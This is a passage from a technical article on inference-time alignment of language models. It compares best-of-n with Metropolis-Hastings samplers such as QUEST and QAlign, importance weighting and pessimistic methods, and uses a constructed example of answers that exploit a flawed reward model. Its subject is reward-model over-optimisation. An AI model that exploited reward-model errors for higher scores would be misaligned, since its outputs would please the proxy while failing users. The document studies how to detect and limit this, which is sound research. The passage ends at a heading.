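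When rewards aren't normally distributed, the conversion from n to β can fail completely. In the three-class example, an exploit's proxy reward is more than nine standard deviations above average. Best-of-57 has an average true reward of 1.97. The rough formula converts n = 57 to β = 0.21, but at that β almost every answer is an exploit and the average true reward is −3.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees* proves, without assuming normality, that best-of-n approaches a tilted distribution if rewards are bounded. But its bound on the divergence between the two contains the exponential of the reward range divided by β. For rewards that extend three standard deviations either side of zero, the bound is billions of nats at n = 1,024, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

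Even where the conversion works, extra computation affects the two methods differently. Faria and Smith point out that increasing n moves best-of-n to a greedier target, further from the reference model. A sampler for the tilted distribution keeps the same target however long it runs, and more steps only bring its outputs closer to the proportions that β sets.

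## How Metropolis-Hastings samples against a reward model

The tilted distribution specifies how often each answer should appear, but a language model cannot sample from it directly. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm approaches this distribution gradually by proposing random changes to an answer and accepting or rejecting each one according to its score.

### The normalising sum

The tilted probability of an answer y is ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so computing Z exactly is infeasible.

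Sampling one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem. The tilted probability of the next token is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions after that token. A reward model that scores only complete answers doesn't provide that average.

Metropolis-Hastings doesn't need Z because it only ever compares two answers. If the current answer is y and the algorithm proposes y′ with probability q(y′ | y), it accepts the proposal with probability:

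min(1, tilted(y′) × q(y | y′) / (tilted(y) × q(y′ | y)))

Both tilted probabilities contain the same Z, which cancels in the ratio. The q terms correct for proposals that favour some answers over others. If the algorithm rejects the proposal, it keeps the current answer and counts it again. The resulting sequence of answers is a Markov chain, meaning that each answer depends on the past only through the one before it.

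The simplest proposal is a fresh answer from the reference model. Then q(y′ | y) is ref(y′), so the reference probabilities also cancel and the acceptance probability is min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β)). *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) proves this for image generators, where the proposal is a fresh sample of the random noise that the generator turns into a picture.

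The rice question shows why this works. Suppose the reference model gives "No" 10% of the time, "No" scores 2 points more than "Yes", and β is 1. When the current answer is "Yes", the algorithm proposes "No" 10% of the time and always accepts it. When the current answer is "No", it proposes "Yes" 90% of the time and accepts it with probability exp(−2), or 0.135, so it switches 12.2% of the time. In the long run, the switches in each direction must balance. If s is the share of "No" answers, then s × 0.122 = (1 − s) × 0.1. This gives s = 45%, which is the tilted probability.

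This balance between every pair of answers is called detailed balance. To reach the right proportions from any starting point, the chain must also be able to get from any answer to any other, and must not cycle through answers in a fixed order.

### Regenerating the end of an answer

Fresh answers are wasteful once the chain holds a good one, because few new answers score as well. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, introduced a proposal that keeps part of the current answer. They designed it for machine translation, with a learned quality metric as the reward model. Each step works as follows:

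1. Choose a position in the current answer at random, with every position equally likely.
2. Keep the tokens before that position, and have the language model write a new ending.
3. Score the new answer and accept it with probability min(1, exp((new score − old score)/β) × old length / new length).

The language model's probabilities don't appear in step 3 because they cancel. Suppose the old answer has L tokens and the new one has L′. The chance of choosing this position and then writing this ending is

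q(new | old) = (1/L) × ref(new ending | start)

and the chance of the reverse move is

q(old | new) = (1/L′) × ref(old ending | start)

The two answers begin in the same way, so the ratio of their tilted probabilities is

tilted(new) / tilted(old) = ref(new ending | start) / ref(old ending | start) × exp((new score − old score)/β)

Multiplying this by q(old | new) / q(new | old) cancels the terms for both endings and leaves exp((new score − old score)/β) × L/L′. The factor L/L′ corrects for the algorithm choosing any particular position less often in a long answer than in a short one. It does not express a preference for short answers.

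Here are three steps on the rice question with β = 1, using made-up scores and treating each word as one token. The chain starts from "No, but it is fine if you reheat it", which has nine words and scores 0.5.

| Step | Words kept | Proposal | Score | Acceptance probability | Random number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "No," | "No, bacteria can grow in it within hours" | 2.0 | 1 | not needed | accepted |
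| 2 | "No, bacteria can grow in" | "No, bacteria can grow in warm rice" | 1.4 | exp(−0.6) × 8/7 = 0.63 | 0.41 | accepted |
| 3 | none | "Yes, if it smells fine" | 0.0 | exp(−1.4) × 7/5 = 0.35 | 0.80 | rejected |

In step 2 the chain moves to an answer with a lower score, which a hill climber would never do. With β = 0.5, the acceptance probability would have been 0.34, and the chain would have rejected the move given the same random number. After step 3 the chain is still at the answer about warm rice and counts it a second time.

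Faria and Smith use the same procedure with reward models trained on people's preferences, and call it QAlign. It only needs the language model to continue a given opening, so it could run on a commercial model whose weights and probabilities are secret. From the many answers in the chain, QAlign picks one by majority vote if the question has a definite answer, or, for open-ended tasks, picks the one that shares the most wording with the others on average.

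The cancellation works only if the model that generates the endings is also the reference model in the target. Faria and colleagues used a decoding temperature of 0.8, which in effect makes the sharpened model the reference. Faria and Smith used a temperature of 1.0.

QUEST's default target also differs from the tilted distribution because it leaves out the reference model and gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/β) alone. On the rice question with β = 1, the share of "No" would be 88% instead of 45%. The acceptance rule for this target includes the probabilities of the old and new endings, and it penalises endings to which the language model assigns high probability. The target does not penalise strange text that the metric overrates, but the language model generates every proposal and seldom produces such text. Faria and colleagues give the tilted version as an alternative,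 which QAlign uses.

Each step regenerates only the ending of an answer, which is half the answer on average, so a chain of 1,000 steps with 300-token answers generates about 150,000 tokens, compared with 300,000 for 1,000 separate answers. But each step has to wait for the previous one. In the translation experiments, running 128 steps for each of 2,000 texts took about six hours on one graphics card, while generating 128 independent translations of each took one hour. Running the large quality metric accounted for part of the extra time.

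### The greedy limit and annealing

As β approaches zero, exp((new score − old score)/β) grows without bound if the new score is higher and approaches zero if it is lower, so the chain accepts every improvement and rejects every decline. If each proposal is a fresh sample from the reference model, the chain always holds the highest-scoring sample so far. It starts with one sample and draws t more, so after t steps Metropolis-Hastings in this limit is exactly best-of-n with n = t + 1.

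If the chain regenerates endings instead, the greedy limit is hill climbing. Most proposals stay close to the current answer, so the chain can get stuck on an answer that few new endings would improve. It doesn't stay stuck forever, because it sometimes chooses the first position and regenerates the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, this happens on average once every 200 steps, and the chain accepts the new answer only if it scores higher than the current one.

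When β is very large and each proposal is a fresh answer from the reference model, the chain accepts nearly every proposal, so its output is a series of random answers from that model. Simulated annealing starts with a large β and lowers it until the chain is greedy, so that early in the run the chain can leave a mediocre answer even if the score drops for a while.

Annealing can also stop at a chosen β, which makes it a way to sample from a difficult target. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, describe a standard path that raises the starting distribution to the power 1 − i/N and the target to the power i/N, for i from 0 to N. If the start is the reference model and the target is the tilted distribution, stage i is:

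ref^(1 − i/N) × (ref × exp(r/β))^(i/N) = ref × exp(r × i / (Nβ))

This is another tilted distribution, with reward temperature βN/i. With a target of β = 0.5 and four stages, the temperatures are 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.5.

The annealing schedule affects which exploits survive. In the three-class example with fresh proposals, the chain always accepts a proposed exploit. At β = 2, it leaves the exploit with probability 0.058 per step, so the exploit lasts about 17 steps. At β = 0.5, the exploit lasts about 25,600 steps. The chain therefore usually leaves an exploit found early in an annealing run but keeps one found near the end. However, if β continues towards zero, a more successful run ends with a higher proxy reward, and in this example the highest proxy rewards all belong to exploits.

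Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs several chains at different temperatures at the same time and sometimes swaps their answers. For two chains with temperatures β₁ and β₂ and scores r₁ and r₂, the probability of accepting a swap is:

min(1, exp((r₂ − r₁) × (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)))

If a chain at β = 0.5 holds an answer scoring 2 and a chain at β = 1 holds one scoring 3, the chains always swap answers. If the scores are reversed, they swap 37% of the time. Swapping lets the greedier chain, at β = 0.5, acquire answers that would have taken it a long time to find alone.

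### Mixing and acceptance rates

A chain mixes well if it moves quickly among all the answers that have substantial probability under its target distribution. The early part of a run still reflects the starting answer, so users usually discard it as burn-in. QUEST has a setting for how many early answers to drop.

The type of proposal makes a large difference. Faria and colleagues generated 25,000 proposals for one sentence by three methods. Changing single tokens almost always lowered the score, while about half of the proposals that regenerated the ending scored higher than the original. But regenerating endings makes it hard to repair a mistake near the beginning. If the third token of a 100-token answer is wrong, only 3% of proposals can change it, and those proposals also replace nearly everything after it. They also report that mixing slows once a chain reaches high-quality text, since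 it then accepts only minor changes. Many of the accepted proposals were also repeats, partly because a language model asked to rewrite the last few words often reproduces them.

A low acceptance rate is one sign of slow mixing. Faria and Smith chose β to give an acceptance rate of about 50% on 128 samples from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This gave β = 1 for a reward model trained on mathematics and β = 0.5 for a general one, which they then used on all five of their general test sets.

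With fresh proposals and normally distributed scores, the acceptance rate in a converged chain is 2 × Φ(−σ / (√2 × β)), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The rate is 48% at β = σ, 16% at β = σ/2 and 0.04% at β = σ/5. A rate of 50% requires β = 1.05σ, which puts the average proxy reward 0.95σ above the reference model's. This is very mild selection, since best-of-3 gains 0.85σ and best-of-4 gains 1.03σ.

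QAlign's proposals keep part of the old answer, so the score typically changes less and the β that gives 50% acceptance is smaller. Choosing β this way still tends to prevent a very greedy value, which may be part of the reason QAlign resisted over-optimisation on its benchmarks. But the acceptance rate depends only on proxy rewards, so it measures how easily the chain moves and can't show whether the scores are right.

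### Other proposals

Several recent papers try to make chains over long answers mix faster. He et al. adapt replica exchange by giving each chain a different length of text instead of a different temperature. In a swap between neighbouring chains, the longer text loses its last chunk of tokens and the shorter one gains a newly written chunk. If the target distribution is tilted by a reward, these swaps require a reward for unfinished answers. Their experiments sharpened the language model's own distribution without using a reward model, so the reported gains over best-of-n on mathematics don't show how the method would behave with a faulty one.

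In *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to models that answer questions about images. They divide reasoning into seven types of step, such as breaking a problem into parts, and retrieve similar solved questions to decide which types to use and in what order. The model writes one reasoning step at a time, and Metropolis-Hastings revises only the latest two. Once the answer exceeds a set number of steps, the method lowers the decoding temperature and sharpens the target.

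Revising a short window keeps the proposals small and reduces the compute they need, but it fixes earlier steps, so the chain no longer samples from the target over complete answers. The target sharpens the model's own distribution instead of tilting it towards a reward, and hand-written terms adjust it to favour words that depend on the image, confident predictions and answers that are neither too short nor repetitive. There is no learned reward model to exploit, although a search could still find flaws in these terms.

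*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats backtracking, in which a model erases part of its answer and tries again, as a way to sample from a tilted distribution when the scores for partial answers contain errors.

### When convergence makes things worse

Faria and Smith present QAlign as a method whose outputs become better aligned with more computation, but this holds only if the target is good.

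In the three-class example with β = 0.5, the target distribution is 72% exploits, with an average true reward of −1.67. With fresh proposals, a chain takes 10,000 steps on average to reach its first exploit. Until then it moves between ordinary and good answers and soon settles at 86% good answers, with an average true reward of 1.72.

Once the chain reaches an exploit, it rarely leaves. It proposes an ordinary answer 90% of the time but accepts it with probability exp(−12), and it proposes a good answer 10% of the time and accepts it with probability exp(−8). Its chance of leaving at each step is therefore 1 in 25,600. The table shows the average over many chains, each starting with a random answer from the reference model.

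| Steps | Chains holding an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 9.3% | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 54.0% | −0.83 |
| 100,000 | 71.9% | −1.67 |

True reward peaks at 1.69 after about 50 steps. After about 4,300 steps, the chain's answer is worse on average than a single random draw. So over-optimisation can occur at a fixed β, as the chain converges.

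The usual checks would probably miss the problem. A burn-in of 50 steps looks long enough because the chain's average has levelled off by then. If a developer ran 20 chains for 100 steps each, there would be an 82% chance that none reached an exploit, and the chains' agreement would look like convergence. Tuning β on 128 samples would reveal an exploit only 1.3% of the time.

How long the chain takes to converge depends on the tilting weights, the ratios of tilted to reference probability. With fresh proposals, the slowest-shrinking part of the difference between the chain's distribution and its target shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/w per step, where w is the largest weight (here 7,190, for the exploits). The more a target raises a rare exploit's probability above its reference probability, the longer the chain seems safe. With β = 1, w is only 240, so the chain converges within about a thousand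 steps, and its target has a respectable average true reward of 0.81.

This is a constructed example, and real chains need not follow the same curve. If exploits resemble good answers, a chain that regenerates endings could find them much sooner. If exploits are unlike anything the reference model normally writes, the chain might not find them in a realistic number of steps.

The translation experiments may include a real case of over-optimisation. Faria and colleagues used the metric CometKiwi-XL as the reward and judged the results with XCOMET-XL. QUEST raised the CometKiwi-XL score for every language pair, but for German to English, ordinary sampling did better on XCOMET-XL. Faria and colleagues suggest that CometKiwi-XL was a poor guide to quality for these texts, and that the chains needed more steps because the test set includes longer passages. More steps would help if the chains were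 too short, but could make the translations worse if CometKiwi-XL was the problem.

QAlign's majority vote can raise or lower the true reward, depending on how varied the exploits' final answers are. If every exploit gives the same wrong answer, a vote over a fully converged chain almost always picks it, and the true reward is −3 instead of −1.67. If the exploits give many different answers and the good responses agree on one, that answer can win even though good responses make up only 24% of the chain.

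The samples also depend on how a program counts rejections. The proof requires the chain to count its current answer again after each rejection, but the published pseudocode for QUEST adds an answer to its list only when it accepts a proposal. Faria and Smith likewise describe QAlign as returning the accepted samples, although their voting formula averages over every step. In the three-class example, a list of accepted proposals would eventually contain 58% ordinary answers, 41% good answers and 0.15% exploits. That is much better than the target distribution, but only because leaving out repeats reduces the weight of all high-scoring answers, including the good ones. Good results from such a program may therefore not be evidence for the tilted distribution.

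### Importance weighting

Importance weighting can also approximate the tilted distribution, without a chain. It draws n answers from the reference model, gives each a weight of exp(r/β) and divides each weight by their total, which replaces the unknown Z. Choosing one answer at random in proportion to its weight gives a softened version of best-of-n. Adding up the weights behind each distinct final answer gives a weighted majority vote. All n answers can be generated at the same time, but none can build on another.

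Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that, for any number of draws, the output of Metropolis-Hastings with fresh proposals is at least as close to the target as that of importance resampling. This holds for KL divergence in both directions and for a wide family of similar measures. Their main subject is combining several language models trained for different goals, but the theorem also covers reward-tilted targets.

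In a test with continuations short enough to list completely, Metropolis-Hastings removed 96.8% of the average divergence with two draws, while importance weighting removed 76.0%. This theoretical advantage seems to have little practical effect on full mathematics answers, where the accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Sampling closer to the target distribution can also lower the true reward. With 10,000 draws in the three-class example, importance weighting returns an exploit about 49% of the time and has an average true reward of about −0.59. Metropolis-Hastings, which is closer to the target, returns an exploit about 54% of the time and has an average true reward of about −0.83.

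Like best-of-n, both methods can return only answers they have drawn. In one family of examples that Kurennoy and colleagues analyse, the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with answer length. Regenerating endings avoids some of these draws, because each proposal starts from part of an answer the chain has already accepted.

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weighting to build on earlier results in a different way. The method adds random noise to the internal values from which the language model computes its logits, scores the resulting answers, and shifts the average noise towards values that produced high-scoring answers. After several rounds, it returns the highest-scoring answer found. It reaches higher proxy rewards than best-of-n with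 the same number of samples, but because it chooses the final answer greedily, those higher rewards could also mean more exploitation of the reward model.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo applies importance weights while answers are still incomplete. It extends many partial answers in parallel, scores them after each chunk, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones. This avoids finishing poor answers and focuses the search on promising beginnings.

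Scoring the beginning of an output fairly is difficult because the correct weight depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all possible endings, the same average that prevents direct sampling. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains functions to estimate this average. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it without training, by generating a few continuations and averaging their weights. For image generators, where the partial output is a noisy picture, *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (2026) describes methods that score a prediction of the finished image, including one that also changes the strength of the reward on a schedule.

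Copying also reduces variety because many surviving answers soon share the same beginning. If the reward model overrates that beginning, the error affects all of them. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues add Metropolis-Hastings steps to restore some variety. When copying produces duplicates with low rewards, their method rewrites the last few blocks of each and accepts or rejects the change using the estimated value of continuations.

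*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) combines the two methods in the opposite order. At each point in the answer, its method draws several candidate continuations and picks one with probability proportional to the reward model's estimate. A Metropolis-Hastings step then determines whether the completed answer replaces the chain's current one. Because the reward model guides these proposals, the chain should need fewer steps than it would with fresh draws from the reference model. But if the reward model overrates partial answers that lead to an exploit, the chain will also reach the exploit sooner.

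## Sampling and greedy selection compared

QAlign, the Metropolis-Hastings method of Faria and Smith, outperforms best-of-n in their experiments, but random sampling is not the only difference between the two methods.

### QAlign's results

The first experiment used school mathematics problems. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model was a copy of it trained on pairs of model-written solutions, chosen by checking the final answers. Faria and Smith generated 4,096 solutions per problem. They compared QAlign, which takes a majority vote over its chain, with best-of-n and two kinds of voting over independent solutions. Plain voting ignores the reward model, and weighted voting uses importance weights.

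On the GSM8K problems, best-of-n improved at first and led QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise. Plain voting soon levelled off. Weighted voting did well but fell behind at larger budgets, while QAlign's error rate kept falling.

GSM-Symbolic varies GSM8K problems by changing the numbers and adding redundant clauses. On these problems, best-of-n and weighted voting lost more accuracy than plain voting, probably because the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K. QAlign matched plain voting, but only with enough computation. Faria and Smith conclude that QAlign is robust to a faulty reward model. This is true in that the reward model did no lasting harm, but plain voting did just as well without using a reward model.

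The second experiment used a general-purpose reward model and an 8-billion-parameter language model, both from the open Tülu 3 family. The table shows percentage accuracy with 1,024 solutions per question. MATH500 contains harder mathematics problems, TruthfulQA contains misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
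|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Plain vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| Plain vote, DPO-trained model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign did best on all five tests among the methods that used the original language model. The DPO-trained model beat QAlign on three of the tests, by less than a point each time, but QAlign had a higher average because of its scores on MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

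### Separating the vote from the sampler

Most of QAlign's advantage over best-of-n probably comes from voting. Plain voting, which uses no reward model, beat best-of-n by 8.8 points on average. Faria and Smith also report that QAlign's average accuracy was 57% higher, in relative terms, than that of a single generated answer, which implies about 43% for the single answer. Plain voting therefore accounts for about 20 of the 24 points that QAlign gained over a single answer. By the same estimate, best-of-1,024 was still about 11 points better than a single answer, although it was past its peak.

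Voting helps when correct solutions agree and mistakes differ, whereas a single overrated solution is enough to determine the output of best-of-n.

The methods also differ in how strongly they select. In the table, best-of-n always chose from all 1,024 solutions, even though its accuracy had peaked at a smaller number, so its selection was too strong. QAlign's selection was probably much milder, since Faria and Smith tuned its β for a 50% acceptance rate.

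A fairer experiment would also apply majority voting to best-of-n. For example, one could divide 1,024 solutions into 64 groups of 16, keep the highest-scoring solution in each group, take a majority vote over those 64, and compare the result with QAlign at the β that gives the same average proxy reward. A second useful test would drop the vote from both methods and compare one random answer from QAlign's chain with the best-of-n answer. If QAlign still did better at equal proxy reward, its advantage would come from the sampler rather than the vote.

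Weighted voting is the closest to such a control in the published results. It targets the same tilted distribution as QAlign and also ends in a vote, but it samples solutions independently instead of in a chain. QAlign's average is 7.9 points higher, and about two thirds of that difference comes from IFEval, the only open-ended test, where shared wording replaces the vote.

The weighted-vote score of 49.5 on IFEval is hard to explain. If all the weights were equal, weighted voting would be the same as plain voting, which scored 72.6. If one solution had all the weight, weighted voting would be the same as best-of-n, which scored 59.3. The actual weights lie between these extremes, but the score is below both. Without IFEval, weighted voting beats plain voting by 1.9 points on average, and QAlign beats weighted voting by another 3.3.

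Those 3.3 points could come from a better approximation to the same target. When β is small compared with the spread of scores, a few solutions dominate a weighted vote. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, n weighted solutions are worth about n × exp(−σ²/β²) equally weighted ones. At β = σ/2, 1,024 weighted solutions are worth about 19. QAlign can instead build on high-scoring solutions by rewriting their endings.

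Approximating a bad target more closely does not prevent over-optimisation. QAlign's results are good evidence that voting over mildly selected answers works well on these tests, but much weaker evidence that random sampling resists over-optimisation when the strength of selection is held fixed.

### The reward-KL frontier

The first argument for greedy selection is its efficiency. The reward-KL frontier is the highest average proxy reward that any method can achieve at each KL divergence from the reference model. It consists of tilted distributions with different values of β, because each one is optimal for the penalised objective at its value of β.

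Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close practical methods come to the frontier. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used a language model and a reward model with about 1 billion parameters each. For safe replies to harmful prompts, they used 7-billion-parameter models. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 answers per prompt, with β between 0.01 and 10, and ran best-of-n with n up to 10,000. Best-of-n was on or near the frontier at every divergence. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO were well below it, even though the researchers searched widely for good training settings and plotted the best run.

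When scores are roughly normal, the frontier gives a gain of σ√(2 × KL), and best-of-n should come close to it. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.83 nats, where the frontier gives 1.92σ, and it gains 1.77σ, or 92% of the maximum. Best-of-1,000 reaches 94%. At the highest divergences measured, the agreement is also partly a result of how the frontier is estimated. With 10,000 answers and a very small β, the estimated frontier puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring answer in the sample, which is also the answer best-of-10,000 returns.

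Reinforcement learning is harder because it must adjust one set of weights to suit every prompt. Faria and Smith argue that this necessarily sacrifices some quality on individual prompts. In return, a trained model needs to generate only one answer per request, instead of the n that best-of-n requires.

The frontier is defined by the reward being optimised, so a method close to it gets a lot of proxy reward per nat, but not necessarily a lot of true reward. A method that finds exploits efficiently would also be close to the frontier.

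In the three-class example, best-of-57 has a KL divergence of 2.28 nats, an average proxy reward of 2.02 and an average true reward of 1.97. A tilted distribution with the same divergence (β = 0.67) has a higher average proxy reward, 2.40, because it is exactly on the frontier. But 22% of its answers are exploits, and its average true reward is only 0.42.

### Ranks and magnitudes

Tilting does much worse than best-of-n in the three-class example because it responds to the size of the differences in score, not just their order. The result depends on the exploit's proxy reward of 6. If that score falls to 2.5, with everything else unchanged, best-of-n behaves exactly as before because the order is the same. Tilting improves greatly. At β = 0.25, the unscaled weights are:

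- ordinary answers: 0.8999 × exp(0) = 0.90
- good answers: 0.1 × exp(2/0.25) = 298.10
- exploits: 0.0001 × exp(2.5/0.25) = 2.20

Dividing by their sum gives 0.3% ordinary answers, 99.0% good answers and 0.7% exploits. The average true reward is 1.96, very close to the maximum for best-of-n.

Varying the exploit's proxy reward further gives the following peaks:

| Exploit's proxy reward | Highest true reward from best-of-n | Highest true reward from tilting |
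|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 2.5 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 0.36 |

Tilting does slightly better than best-of-n when the exploit's score is below about 2.4. At those scores, the reward model rates exploits and good answers almost equally, so tilting leaves their relative frequency close to the original 1 in 1,000. Best-of-n always returns an exploit if it draws one, even if the exploit scores only slightly higher than the good answers, so the risk of returning one grows with every extra draw.

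Which approach is safer depends on the reward model's errors. Using only the ranks of the scores is safer when the worst errors are very large, as they often are when a search reaches unfamiliar answers. Using the magnitudes is safer when exploits score only slightly higher than other answers, partly because best-of-n treats a small difference in score as decisive even though it may be only noise.

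### The case against best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a method can guarantee, given only that the reward model is accurate on average. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's answers. They judge a method by its shortfall, how far its average true reward falls below that of a better model chosen for comparison.

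The guarantee also depends on coverage, C. This is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better model to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the better model's answers. When C is large, the reference model rarely gives the desired answers. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √C × ε, even with unlimited computation, because the reward model doesn't contain enough information.

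For best-of-n, the shortfall has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most:

C/n + √n × ε

The first part is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of choosing an overrated one. Let w be the factor by which best-of-n changes an answer's probability. The average error of the selected answers equals the average of w × error over the reference model's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(average of w²) × ε. Since w never exceeds n and averages 1, the average of w² is at most n, so the average error is at most √n × ε.

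This is a worst-case figure. In the three-class example ε is 0.09, so at n = 57 the bound allows the selected answers to be overrated by 0.68 on average, but they are actually overrated by 0.05.

The two parts are equal when n = (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then about C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3). If C is near 1 and ε is 0.001, best-of-n can guarantee a shortfall of no more than around 0.01, while the theoretical limit is around 0.001. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly whatever n the developer chooses, because increasing n to find better answers also increases the exposure to errors.

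### A pessimistic alternative

Their proposed method, called InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which for this purpose is half the average of (w − 1)². The best distribution under this penalty is:

new probability = reference probability × max(0, (proxy reward − c) / β)

Here β is again the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and c is a cut-off set so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers scoring below c have zero probability. Above c, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially.

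The penalty keeps the average of w² small, and this average is the quantity that limits the damage in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. The method is pessimistic in the sense that it limits how much any reward model with error ε could have harmed the search.

To run it, a developer draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate c. The method then goes through the answers in random order, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. As in QAlign, increasing n brings the output closer to the chosen target without making the target greedier. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the theoretical limit. For any fixed β, performance may fall as n grows, but never below a guaranteed level.

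The tilted distribution doesn't have the same guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that it can miss the limit however β is chosen. Sampling from it by this accept-or-reject method may also take around exp(R/β) draws, where R is the range of the rewards, while the pessimistic version needs only about R/β. So this theory supports using computation for something other than best-of-n, but it doesn't support the target that QAlign samples from.

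In the three-class example, the pessimistic method at β = 0.2 gives 99.7% good answers and 0.3% exploits, with an average true reward of 1.985. The cut-off is close to zero, so an exploit with a score of 6 gets only three times the weight of a good answer with a score of 2. Under the tilted distribution at β = 0.5, the same exploit gets about 3,000 times the weight of the good answer. Tilting fails here because it uses an exponential, not because it uses the magnitudes of the scores.

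The experiments are less decisive than the theorems. Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 answers per question and drew repeated samples from them, using four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n on GSM8K rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method kept improving. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the reference model, the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 answers.

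| Reward model | GSM8K: pessimistic / best-of-n | MMLU: pessimistic / best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic / best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the reported error ranges are clearly separate in only one, OASST on GSM8K. The comparisons also favour the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

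They suspect that the tests narrowed the gap. Every test answer is either right or wrong, and the ideal model chooses evenly among the right answers, so no answer needs more than C times its original probability. Another of their theorems shows that, under this condition, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal.

### Expected reward or win rate

Block, a co-author of that paper, later defended best-of-n with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They judge methods by win rate, the chance that a selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the reference model, with ties counting half. To measure the reward model's error, they replace ε with e, the share of pairs of reference answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, again counting ties as half.

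They justify the change by arguing that people who train reward models usually have only comparisons. Comparisons show which answer is better but are a poor guide to how much better it is, so a numerical true reward may be artificial. In addition, multiplying every proxy reward by ten changes neither best-of-n's choices nor e, but it can greatly increase ε.

With these measures, the shortfall of best-of-n in win rate is at most about:

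n × e + E(n)

leaving out logarithms. E(n) is the part of the better model's probability that exceeds n times the reference probability, and it represents answers that n draws may fail to find. The first term arises because best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it makes misranked comparisons at most n times as common. Sriraman and Block prove that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee much less than the best value of this sum. With a well-chosen n, then, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

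The two papers don't contradict each other. In Huang and colleagues' bad cases for best-of-n, a small set of answers that the reference model rarely gives has a large effect on average reward. These answers hardly affect the win rate, because the worst an answer can do is lose its comparison.

The three-class example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that an exploit has a true reward of −300 instead of −3. It loses to ordinary answers in either case, so every win rate stays the same:

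| n | Win rate | Average true reward if exploits are worth −3 | Average true reward if exploits are worth −300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 87.3% | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| 60 | 94.3% | 1.97 | 0.19 |

A developer who maximises win rate would choose n = 60 whether exploits are worth −3 or −300. One who maximises average true reward would choose about the same n if exploits are worth −3, but n = 18 if they are worth −300.

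Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one equally as losses. That makes it a reasonable objective for a chatbot that writes poems, where a bad answer does little more harm than a dull one, but a poor one for a system that gives medical advice or runs commands on a server. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor. Most of the tests in both Faria and Smith's experiments and those of Huang and colleagues are of this kind, so their results can't show which objective is better.

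### Choosing from the top fraction

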